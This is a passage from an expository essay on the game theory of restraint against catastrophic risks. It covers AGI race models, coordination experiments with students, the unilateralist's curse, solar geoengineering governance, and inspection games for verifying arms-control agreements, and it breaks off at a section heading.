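Equal rivals face a stag hunt over a wide range of assumptions about how bad a catastrophe would be. With a gap of 0.2 between them, there is instead a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races anyway. Racing against a paused rival would raise the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 97 per cent, and the laggard's from 12 to 38 per cent. The 15 per cent risk of catastrophe arises only if the racing state wins, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 14.6 per cent if the leader alone races and 5.7 per cent if the laggard alone does. The laggard therefore has more reason to race, although both states would suffer equally in a catastrophe.

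A smaller prize makes the laggard easier to restrain. If the loser gets 30 per cent of what a safe winner gets, the laggard stops racing once C reaches 2.2, instead of 3.6. Greater uncertainty also lowers this threshold. Doubling σ to 0.2 reduces it to 1.6, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

The model treats the race as a single decision that ends when one state succeeds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might carry on and build a dangerous system of its own. The model omits this possibility, which is a serious flaw when one actor could harm everyone. They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more attractive to states as concern about AI grows. They cite open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes, which show that more people are worried but cannot show what value a government would put on C when deciding whether to stop.

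### Why a larger disaster might not slow a race

In both of these games, a large enough danger eventually makes restraint worthwhile. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do everything the human mind can. Two states are racing, and the first to deploy AGI becomes the leader. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, I the leader's investment and D the cost of a global disaster to each state. The follower receives a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are

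- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

Both contain the same expected loss, (1 − π)D. When a state compares leading with following, that loss cancels out, and leading is better whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I.

The size of the disaster does not appear in this condition. Tan names this the cancellation effect.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The investment costs 10, the follower gets no share of AGI's value, and each state would lose 500 in a disaster. The leader's expected payoff is then −30 and the follower's is −100, so each state would rather deploy first than second. If each state would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead, the expected payoffs fall to −130 and −200, but leading is still better by 70.

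Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of AGI values at which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. In the example, states prefer leading to following once AGI is worth 12.5, but they expect to gain from deploying only when it is worth more than 137.5. If the harm from a disaster is set at 1,000, the second threshold rises to 262.5 and the first stays the same, so a worse disaster widens the region. Tan therefore expects even a serious but survivable AI accident to do little to slow the race. It might speed up the race if each state believed its own system was safer than its rival's.

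In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race because a state can expect to avoid disaster by waiting. If it does not strike first, it can expect peace to continue, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. A state that waits in the AGI race still suffers the consequences if its rival makes a mistake.

The algebra is correct, but it compares leading only with following and omits the case where neither state deploys. In the example, both states would then get 0, which is better than −30. The cancellation effect corresponds to one half of Conitzer's flammable house example, in which a tenant whose neighbour is certain to light candles gains by lighting them too, however much the house is worth. It does not show that either tenant should be the first to light candles.

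Tan defends the comparison by distinguishing a race already under way from the decision to start one. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, had modelled that decision and found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from an AI disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's states are already racing, and each assumes that the other will keep accelerating. The disagreement is therefore about whether rivals in a race can still influence each other, and a larger D cannot settle it.

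### Why a larger disaster might stop a race

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival firms that keep adjusting to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Once the more advanced firm's technology is ahead, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may strike at any moment, at a rate λ called the hazard. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

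The firms may race, which means developing at full speed for ever, or pace themselves by staying level with safety. If the hazard is the same however far they are ahead of safety, the result depends on its size:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no stable arrangement of the kind studied keeps them level with safety permanently.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can be stable.
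- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and perpetual racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1.

The lower limit comes from comparing the case where both firms race with the case where both pace. If both race, each develops faster by 1 − g. Each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's progress cancels part of the gain. If the hazard is smaller than this extra growth, both firms prefer racing to pacing. They count only their own profits, so a race that suits them may still be very bad for everyone else.

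The upper limit reflects what a firm can achieve by slowing down alone. A firm that is slightly ahead of its rival and level with safety can slow to the pace of safety. This removes the hazard until the rival catches up, but the firm gives up extra growth of (1 − g)α in the meantime. If the hazard exceeds this lost growth, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so racing cannot remain stable indefinitely.

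Between the two limits, the firms face a stag hunt. If both prefer pacing to racing, they can sustain it, which is not always true in Conitzer's game. When one firm abandons pacing, its rival sees the change at once and starts racing too, so the choice is between pacing together and racing together. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain. Starting late makes it harder. If safety research has already fallen far behind, the leader would lose so much by waiting that it keeps racing despite the danger.

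### What separates the two results

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits without wiping them out. The difference matters, because under Tan's formulas, giving the follower 48 per cent of AGI's value would remove the suicide region entirely in the example where each state loses 500 in a disaster. Without any sharing, removing it would require the leader to post collateral worth 1,000, twice each state's loss, and forfeit it for deploying an uncertified system. Tan concedes that no state or company could post collateral on the scale of a global catastrophe.

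A scenario in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two causes of racing between laboratories, which are competition for the prize and each laboratory's disregard for the risk it imposes on the others. Three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Under a common rule that maximised their joint gain, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 per cent. Removing the competition for the prize first would achieve more than nine-tenths of that reduction. Averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, the prize accounts for 65 per cent. These figures assume a 75 per cent risk at full speed, and if that risk is 25 per cent, the average share falls to 44 per cent. The scenario gives a reason to think that the fear of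 losing drives much of the race, but the exact percentages deserve little confidence.

The two results also differ in whether a rival can respond. Tan's game ends when one state deploys, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up or slow down at any time. A real developer can respond to a rival's progress while the work takes months or years, but it might have no time to respond to a final breakthrough.

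Some company leaders have described their preferences as those of a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was willing to support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. Such statements require no sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of how the companies would behave.

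The models differ on whether stopping reduces the danger. In Tan's model, a state that waits is no safer, because its rival immediately deploys an equally risky system. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the more advanced firm's technology, so that firm protects both when it slows down, and the delay gives safety research time to catch up. The other firm doesn't reduce the danger by stopping, because the leader's technology remains just as dangerous.

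A leader also loses its power to reduce the danger if its rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which the follower is six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its early progress by picking up the leader's advances. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of advances to pick up and needs 12 months to catch up. A leader can therefore hold back to some extent on its own. But if the follower keeps racing, some domestic safety rules raise the overall chance of a catastrophe, even though they make the leader less likely to cause one. This is because they delay the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up and have very capable and dangerous systems of its own. A pause by both countries would avoid this and leave both better off, although each would still be tempted to advance in secret.

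A larger danger encourages a state to hold back only if the state believes that doing so will reduce the danger, either directly or by changing what its rival does. A state that believes its rival will go ahead regardless has much less reason to stop. A government's behavior could therefore differ greatly depending on which of these it believes, even if its estimate of the danger stayed the same.

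### When rivals can hide their progress

Secrecy weakens a rival's ability to respond. Companies often use their newest AI models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh study the case where rivals see such progress only after a fixed delay. A firm that races during the delay gains a lead of 1 − g for every unit of time it goes unnoticed. Its rival may then start racing too but can no longer catch up.

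Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is low, and can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper limit. In between, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 again, and future profits discounted at a rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at a hazard of 0.6. The more dangerous the technology, the less a cheat gains from a hidden lead, because a disaster is likely to end the race sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work.

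Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can stop development but never restart it. Only further development creates new danger, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep using what they have built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the hazard eventually becomes large enough, the race ends once further development is no longer worth the risk. In one example, firms that always split the market equally stop at a hazard of 0.3, while firms that compete for market share may continue until it reaches 0.8.

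If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become self-enforcing, and disaster is then certain. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware that it has stopped, continues to endanger both. Faster detection generally helps. But when each firm is unsure whether the other is rational, a moderate improvement in detection can lead both to wait for the other to stop first, and only a further improvement makes it worthwhile to stop without waiting.

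Armstrong and colleagues found that information could increase the danger. In their example of two hostile teams, the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns how skilled it is, and stays there if each also learns how skilled the other is. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Tan similarly expects that near the end of a race, a state that sees its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system.

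These findings are compatible because the effect of information depends on what a state can do with it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its precautions only once and cannot make them depend on what the other does, so a team that learns a rival is close can only respond by taking more risk. When states can keep adjusting, each can hold back for as long as it sees the other doing so, and being able to see each other's progress helps both to stop.

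## Do large numbers and doubt about the danger defeat restraint?

Two rivals can both hold back if each is confident that the other will. With twenty actors, each needs that confidence in the other nineteen. Each may also have to decide without knowing how far anyone can go before disaster strikes. Economists and psychologists have studied both difficulties in experiments where people play for small sums of money.

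### When the lowest effort decides

In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment on a weakest-link game. In each round, every player secretly chose a level of effort from 1 to 7. A player's earnings rose with the lowest number anyone had chosen and fell with the player's own number. Devetag and Ortmann's *When and Why* (2006) reprints the payoffs, which fit a simple formula:

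earnings in dollars = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest choice) − 0.10 × (own choice)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Once a group had settled on 7, nobody could gain by choosing a lower number, so the game was a larger version of the stag hunt, with no temptation to free-ride.

Coordination nevertheless collapsed in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, and the lowest choice in each was 1 from the fourth round onwards. When the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the results of this and similar experiments as they stood after five rounds.

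| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The payoffs help to explain why group size matters so much. Choosing 7 rather than 6 earns a player 10 cents more if everyone else chooses 7, and 10 cents less if anyone does not. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all the others will do so is above 50 per cent. In a pair, a player needs to be more than 50 per cent sure of one partner. In a group of fifteen, a player who is 95 per cent sure of each of the other fourteen has only a 49 per cent chance (0.95^14) that all of them will choose 7, and should choose a lower number.

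Devetag and Ortmann think coordination failure is the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They point to later experiments in which groups did better because the reward for success was larger, the game lasted longer or players could raise their effort in smaller steps. In some two-player stag hunts, failure disappeared when both players could send messages. Large groups have had more trouble coordinating, and Weber cites experiments in which they struggled even when they could communicate.

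Weber found that a large group can succeed if it starts small. None of the five groups that began with twelve players kept its lowest choice above 1. Other groups began with two players and gradually grew to twelve. When newcomers could see how the group had played before they joined, several groups kept their lowest choice above 1, and some kept it at 7. The groups that grew without showing newcomers this history failed.

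Weber's experiment suggests that states should make an agreement on a dangerous technology while only a few of them have it, so that those that acquire it later see a record of restraint. But treaty members lack the control Weber had over when newcomers entered the game, because they cannot decide when another state learns to make a pathogen.

### Reaching a target together

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a different game in 2008, in which contributions add up. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it did not, they all risked losing that money. The experimenters set this risk at 90, 50 or 10 per cent and ran ten groups at each level.

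Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one did when it was 50 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent. The failures at 10 per cent are not evidence against cooperation, because a fair share of the fund cost each student €20 and left €20, while students in a group that paid nothing would keep €36 on average. At 90 per cent, paying a fair share still left €20, but paying nothing left an average of only €4. Half of the groups still fell short at that risk, though only narrowly.

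Free-riding was possible here because one student could make up for another's low contribution. The students also knew exactly how much the group needed, while states trying to avoid a catastrophe often don't know how much they need.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether this knowledge matters. They divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for the group and another €20 set aside to cover losses. Each student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip given to the group paid each member 5 cents. But if the group gave fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15 in a "catastrophe". Before choosing, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, both non-binding.

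In some groups the threshold was 150 chips, and in others a spinning wheel set it between 100 and 200 after everyone had chosen. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew the size of the loss or knew only that it would be between €10 and €20.

- With a known threshold and a known loss, 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe.
- With a known threshold and an uncertain loss, all 10 did.
- With an uncertain threshold, none of 20 groups did, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. At best, a group reduced its chance of catastrophe to 80 per cent.

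Cooperation was unaffected when players were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but it collapsed when they were unsure of the threshold that would trigger it. Groups facing an uncertain threshold proposed to give more than the others, about 166 chips on average, but gave only about half that. The only two failures with a known threshold each happened because one player gave far less than promised.

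The reason is how much one more chip benefits the player who gives it. Suppose the threshold is 150 and all ten players are giving 15 chips. A player who keeps back one chip saves €1 but causes a catastrophe that costs them €15. No one wants to do this, so the players are in a coordination game and need only agree on who gives what. If the threshold may instead lie anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip changes the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point. That change is worth 15 cents to the giver, who also gets the usual 5 cents, but the chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they are again in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would all like everyone to give the extra chip but each would rather keep their own.

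Between these two cases there should be a point at which cooperation gives way to free-riding. Let the threshold be equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width R. Let X be the loss in a catastrophe, c the cost of an expensive chip and b the benefit of each chip to its giver. Giving the last chip is worthwhile if X/R + b is at least c, or

R ≤ X/(c − b).

With the values in the experiment, the limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five conditions, some on each side of this limit, with 100 students in each condition.

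| Threshold | Return to the giver on the last €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed roughly where the formula predicted. In the 145–155 condition, even the six groups that did not reach safety had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, while all ten groups at 140–160 suffered one. The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same groups. If so, only the three middle rows are new evidence.

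The formula also implies, more hopefully, that players can tolerate more uncertainty when the disaster is worse, because X is in the numerator. If each player had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, giving the last chip would have been worthwhile even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. A state that expected an engineered pandemic to kill much of its population might therefore hold back despite great doubt about where the danger begins, but only if it believed that its own restraint changed the odds.

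### What later experiments found

Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, ran a similar game with 580 students in Vienna, with a different result. When the game added together all ten players' chips, an uncertain threshold made no significant difference to contributions or success. The players mostly kept their pledges, which few had done in Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier study. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that practice rounds may have mattered, because Barrett and Dannenberg's students had played five and seen how others behaved, while the students in Vienna had played none. They are not sure that so small a change explains the difference. If it does, the original result is sensitive to small changes in the experiment.

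Their other result is more relevant to single-actor risk. Some groups played under the weakest-link rule, so every player had to reach the threshold individually. Most of these groups succeeded when the threshold was known to be 15 chips each, but they were almost certain to fail when it could be anywhere from 10 to 20. A player thinking of giving 18 chips had to consider whether all nine others would do the same, because if one gave only 12, the extra six would be useless. Large numbers and uncertainty about the danger therefore make each other worse under the weakest-link rule. The chance to exchange pledges first helped these groups more than it helped groups whose contributions were added together.

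Other researchers have let players respond to one another over ten rounds, which is closer to how states behave. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) put 240 people in Australia into groups of six. When the threshold was known to be $120, 90 per cent of groups reached it. Only 30 per cent reached $120 when the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240. Some groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to $84–156 made little difference. When it narrowed to $108–132, 70 per cent of groups reached $120, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement could have been chance.

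In a larger experiment by the same researchers, groups sometimes failed even when they knew the threshold. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, recruited 750 people online and put them into groups of five. When players had to give half of their money on average, all groups succeeded with a known threshold and 80 per cent with an uncertain one. When they had to give three-quarters, only 64 and 28 per cent succeeded. Some groups started with the easier target and learned halfway through that the danger was closer than they had thought. They gave more after the warning, but at most 36 per cent of them reached the higher target, even when the warning was very precise.

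### Can students stand in for states?

These experiments are better evidence about how incentives work than about how often states will fail. Groups in Germany, Australia and online cooperated less when the threshold was uncertain, at least when the target was demanding, and so did groups in the Vienna study under the weakest-link rule. These results are reasonable support for the theory, but the size of the effect varied a lot with the rules of the game, which researchers chose for convenience. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to match a range of 100 tokens to the uncertainty that governments face.

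States differ from the students in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. Governments can hire experts, negotiate for years, inspect one another and punish defectors, while the students could only send a few numbers and then choose. But the students could lose only the experimenters' money, and they answered to no voters, army or industry. States are also very unequal. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated Milinski's game with starting sums between €20 and €60, and the poorer players contributed a disproportionate share of the effort.

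Living through a real disaster may not change behaviour much either. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021), greater risk led players to cooperate more. Vriens and colleagues (2024) compared two long experiments of this kind, one run before the Covid-19 pandemic and one after it began. Contributions, success rates and players' views of how much people ought to give were much the same in both.

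### The unilateralist's curse

In all these games, people fail because they don't trust others or would rather leave contributing to others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem that remains even when everyone wants what is best for the world. Several actors can each take a step that affects everyone. Each must judge separately whether the step would do more good than harm, and any of them may be wrong. The step happens if even one actor decides in favour, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic actor.

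Suppose that publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory able to publish it has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If the laboratories' errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 23 per cent with five laboratories and 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20) with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and pay too much.

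The synthesis of horsepox may be a real case of the unilateralist's curse. Researchers at the University of Alberta built the virus, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought by mail, for about $100,000. Many biosecurity experts feared that a published account would help somebody recreate smallpox. The researchers argued that the work could lead to a safer vaccine. Two journals declined the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. The physician Gregory Lewis argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that year that the case showed the curse, because one willing laboratory and one willing journal were enough to get the work published, even if all the others refused.

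Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position follow a "principle of conformity", by making themselves less likely to act alone than their own judgement would suggest. They describe three ways of doing so:

- The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which may remove the disagreement.
- An actor who cannot consult the others can allow for the fact that its decision matters only if all of them hold back. If nineteen competent laboratories have looked at the same question and declined, the twentieth has reason to think that it has made a mistake.
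- The actors can defer to the group, for instance by taking a vote or leaving the decision to a regulator, even if some of them remain convinced that the result is wrong.

Under the second method, each of the twenty laboratories would have to reduce its own chance of a mistake from 5 per cent to about 0.26 per cent to bring the total risk back down to 5 per cent. It could do this by acting only when the benefits seemed to exceed the harm by a wide margin.

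A stricter standard also makes laboratories more likely to reject something useful. If their errors follow a bell curve, a laboratory that would have recognised an equally beneficial step 95 per cent of the time would now do so only 69 per cent of the time. This hardly matters if twenty laboratories can take the step, because one of them almost certainly will. But if the other nineteen lack the means or the interest, the world loses the benefit 31 per cent of the time instead of 5. How cautious an actor should be therefore depends on how many others are able and willing to act, which it may not know. Giving everyone a veto would block too many good proposals. If each of twenty actors has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good proposal, at least one will block it 64 per cent of the time.

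Acting alone is sometimes right. In April 2003 the retired military surgeon Jiang Yanyong told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government admitted. The Chinese authorities soon began to report the true numbers, which other countries needed to respond. If Jiang had followed a rule of deferring to colleagues or to the government, he would have stayed silent. The principle of conformity is easier to defend when the group has honestly considered the question than when its members are afraid to speak or have something to hide.

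The figure of 64 per cent is too high if the actors tend to make the same mistakes, as laboratories often will if they read the same journals and consult the same experts. A more practical problem is that the principle restrains only those who accept it. Careful people are likely to adopt it first, while an overconfident actor, whose judgement most needs correcting, may see no reason to.

### When one actor sets the temperature for all

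Bostrom and colleagues include solar geoengineering among their examples. Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight into space, most often by spreading sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, where it forms a thin haze. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo created such a haze and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a deliberate programme would cost an average of $2.25 billion a year over its first fifteen years, which many governments could afford.

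The economist Martin Weitzman called this the free-driver problem in a 2015 article, *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*. Unlike a free-rider, a free-driver does too much, because acting is cheap and others share the harm. The countries want different temperatures, and the one that wants the most cooling can provide it for everybody. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which the one who acts has made a mistake.

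Suppose five equally large countries would ideally like 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. If the cost is negligible, the last country will cool the planet by 1.5 degrees, and the others will have no cheap way to reverse the excess. If each country's loss is its distance from its ideal, the total loss is 4.8 degrees. A majority vote would settle on 0.4 degrees and reduce the total to 1.9.

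Weitzman's remedy is a vote with a higher hurdle. Let each degree of excessive cooling cost a country h, and each degree of insufficient cooling cost it l. More cooling then reduces the total loss only if the share of countries in favour exceeds

h/(h + l).

If too much cooling is twice as harmful as too little, the required majority is two-thirds, and the five countries would stop at 0.2 degrees. The rule balances these two errors, which are also problems for the principle of conformity. It does not explain why the country that wants 1.5 degrees would accept the result.

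In a laboratory experiment reported in 2020, Anna Lou Abatayo and colleagues found free-driving: players who wanted different amounts of a shared good produced more of it than was best for the group. In some games, players could also cancel out one another's efforts, as a country might by releasing a warming gas. These games led to heavy losses and very unequal earnings because players spent money counteracting one another.

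A free-driver would have less freedom in practice than in Weitzman's model. The haze falls out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so a country would have to keep aircraft flying for decades in full view of everyone else. Powerful states could threaten sanctions or attack its airfields, and a small country would probably have to give in. A great power, or a group of states backed by one, would be harder to stop. Other states would at least have time to object, unlike after the release of a contagious pathogen. But stopping suddenly after many years would also be dangerous, because the warming that the haze had prevented would then occur quickly.

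### Outdoor tests and attempts at a ban

Opponents have stopped several small outdoor experiments. Harvard University researchers planned to release a small amount of material from a balloon and study how it spread. In 2021 they called off a test flight in Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected. The university ended the project in 2024. That year, the city of Alameda, California, halted a University of Washington trial that studied how to brighten clouds by spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier.

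Other organisations have continued. The American company Make Sunsets has released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide since 2022, in amounts far too small to affect the climate. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced £56.8 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. That October the company Stardust Solutions, which is developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million from investors. Unlike the actors in Weitzman's model, a company that hopes to sell cooling to governments has a commercial reason to want more cooling.

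Attempts to ban solar geoengineering have mostly been national or local. After Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico without permission, the country announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit the practice. Tennessee banned it in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025, partly in response to a conspiracy theory that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals. Such laws can prevent experiments within a territory but cannot protect it from the effects of a programme elsewhere.

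Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in 2010 that states should refrain from large-scale geoengineering, but the decision is not binding and the United States does not belong to the convention. At the United Nations Environment Assembly in 2024, governments could not agree even to set up an expert group on geoengineering, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal. African environment ministers have called for an international agreement not to use the technology. At the end of 2025, no treaty banned it, and no international body had the power to decide how much cooling, if any, the world should have.

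## How sure must a verifier be, and how soon?

Most programmes that states want to forbid are easier to hide than a fleet of aircraft spraying sulphur dioxide. A state that gives up such a programme will want to know how likely it is to catch a partner that cheats, and whether it would find out in time to respond. It does not need to be certain of catching every cheat, because a high enough chance of detection can deter a rational government from cheating.

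### The chance of being caught

Suppose that cheating gains a state G if nobody notices and costs it F if somebody does. If p is the chance of detection, cheating brings the state on average

(1 − p)G − pF.

This is negative, so a state expects to lose by cheating, when p is greater than G/(G + F). With G = 10 and F = 5, the threshold is about 67 per cent. Raising the penalty from 5 to 20 lowers it to 33 per cent, so states with a limited ability to detect cheating can partly compensate by punishing it more severely. If the gain rises to 40 and the penalty stays at 5, the threshold rises to 89 per cent.

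Technologies with which one actor could harm everyone tend to have high thresholds. A foam maker that secretly uses CFC-11 saves a little money, whereas a state with a secret lead in a decisive weapon might gain a lot. Other states may be afraid to punish it once it has the weapon, which would make F small when G is large.

### Detection in time

Discovering the illegal CFC-11 years late did little lasting damage, but with single-actor risk, detection has to come before anyone uses the technology. The p in the formula then has to be the chance of detection within the breakout time, the time a state needs to reach the forbidden capability once it starts to cheat. If inspectors have a chance q of finding the programme in any one month, and the months are independent, their chance of finding it within n months is

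1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 20 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Breakout time | Chance of detection before it ends |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% |
| 2 months | 36% |
| 4 months | 59% |
| 6 months | 74% |
| 12 months | 93% |

If deterrence requires a 67 per cent chance of detection, the same inspectors deter a state that needs six months to break out, but not one that needs two. To deter the faster state, they would have to raise their monthly chance of detection to 42 per cent. An agreement can also lengthen the breakout time, for instance by making states dismantle equipment that would take weeks to rebuild.

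Other governments also need time to respond. If they take two months to agree on a response and carry it out, inspectors have only four months to detect a six-month breakout in time, and their chance of doing so falls from 74 to 59 per cent.

The formula overstates the chance of detection if some hiding places are much better than others. If half of all secret programmes are in places where inspectors would never look, the chance of detection never exceeds 50 per cent, however long the breakout time.

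Deterrence also works only on governments that weigh gains against losses. A state that miscalculates or is desperate may cheat even when the chance of detection is 74 per cent, and about one such attempt in four will go undetected. That failure rate would be tolerable for most weapons, but much less so for a technology with which one actor could harm everyone.

### The inspection game

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so they must choose where and when to look, and a cheat will try to guess their choice. Mathematicians have studied this contest since it came up in disarmament talks in the 1960s. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) define an inspection game as one between an inspector and an inspected party that may have an interest in breaking its obligations. The ideal solution is an inspection scheme that leads the inspected party to meet those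 obligations.

In the simplest version, a visit lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and always uncovers cheating in time to prevent harm. Undetected cheating lowers the inspector's payoff by 20. The state's payoffs are G = 10 and F = 5, as above.

| | State complies | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Inspector −1, state 0 | Inspector −1, state −5 |
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, state 0 | Inspector −20, state 10 |

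No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always visited, the state would comply and the visits would waste money. If the inspector then stopped visiting, the state would cheat. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random. The inspector visits 67 per cent of the time, which leaves the state indifferent between cheating and complying. The state cheats 5 per cent of the time, which leaves the inspector indifferent between paying 1 for a visit and risking a loss of 20.

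Each side's behaviour thus depends on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty rises from 5 to 20, the state still cheats 5 per cent of the time, but the inspector visits less often, 33 per cent of the time.

The inspector can do better by announcing that it will visit slightly more than 67 per cent of the time, on days chosen at random. Cheating then leaves the state worse off on average, so it always complies, and the inspector's average cost falls from 1 unit to about 0.67. The plan is hard to stick to because, after some years without a violation, the governments that pay for inspections will be tempted to cut them. This is a reason to write the number of inspections into the treaty.

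In practice, an inspector can miss cheating during a visit. If a visit uncovers cheating 90 per cent of the time, the inspector has to visit 74 per cent of the time to reach the threshold. If a visit uncovers cheating less than 67 per cent of the time, even constant visits will not deter this state.

### False alarms

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Like any statistical test, an inspection can miss a cheat or accuse an honest party. When cheating is rare, false accusations can easily outnumber true ones.

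Suppose that 2 per cent of parties cheat, and that a test catches 90 per cent of cheats but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest parties. In 1,000 tests, it will flag 18 of the 20 cheats and 49 of the 980 honest parties. Only 18 of the 67 flagged parties, or about 27 per cent, are cheats.

A flag is therefore a reason to test again. If inspectors give the 67 flagged parties a second test that is just as accurate and errs independently of the first, about 16 cheats and 2 or 3 honest parties will fail both, so 87 per cent of those still under suspicion will be guilty. But the two tests together catch only 81 per cent of cheats, and the second one takes time. Inspectors have that time if the breakout time is long, but if it is short, governments may have to choose between acting on a suspicion that is probably wrong and waiting until it is too late.

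False alarms also weaken the reason to comply. A state that expects to be punished sometimes even if it complies has less to lose by cheating, and may refuse to join.

### What counts as adequate

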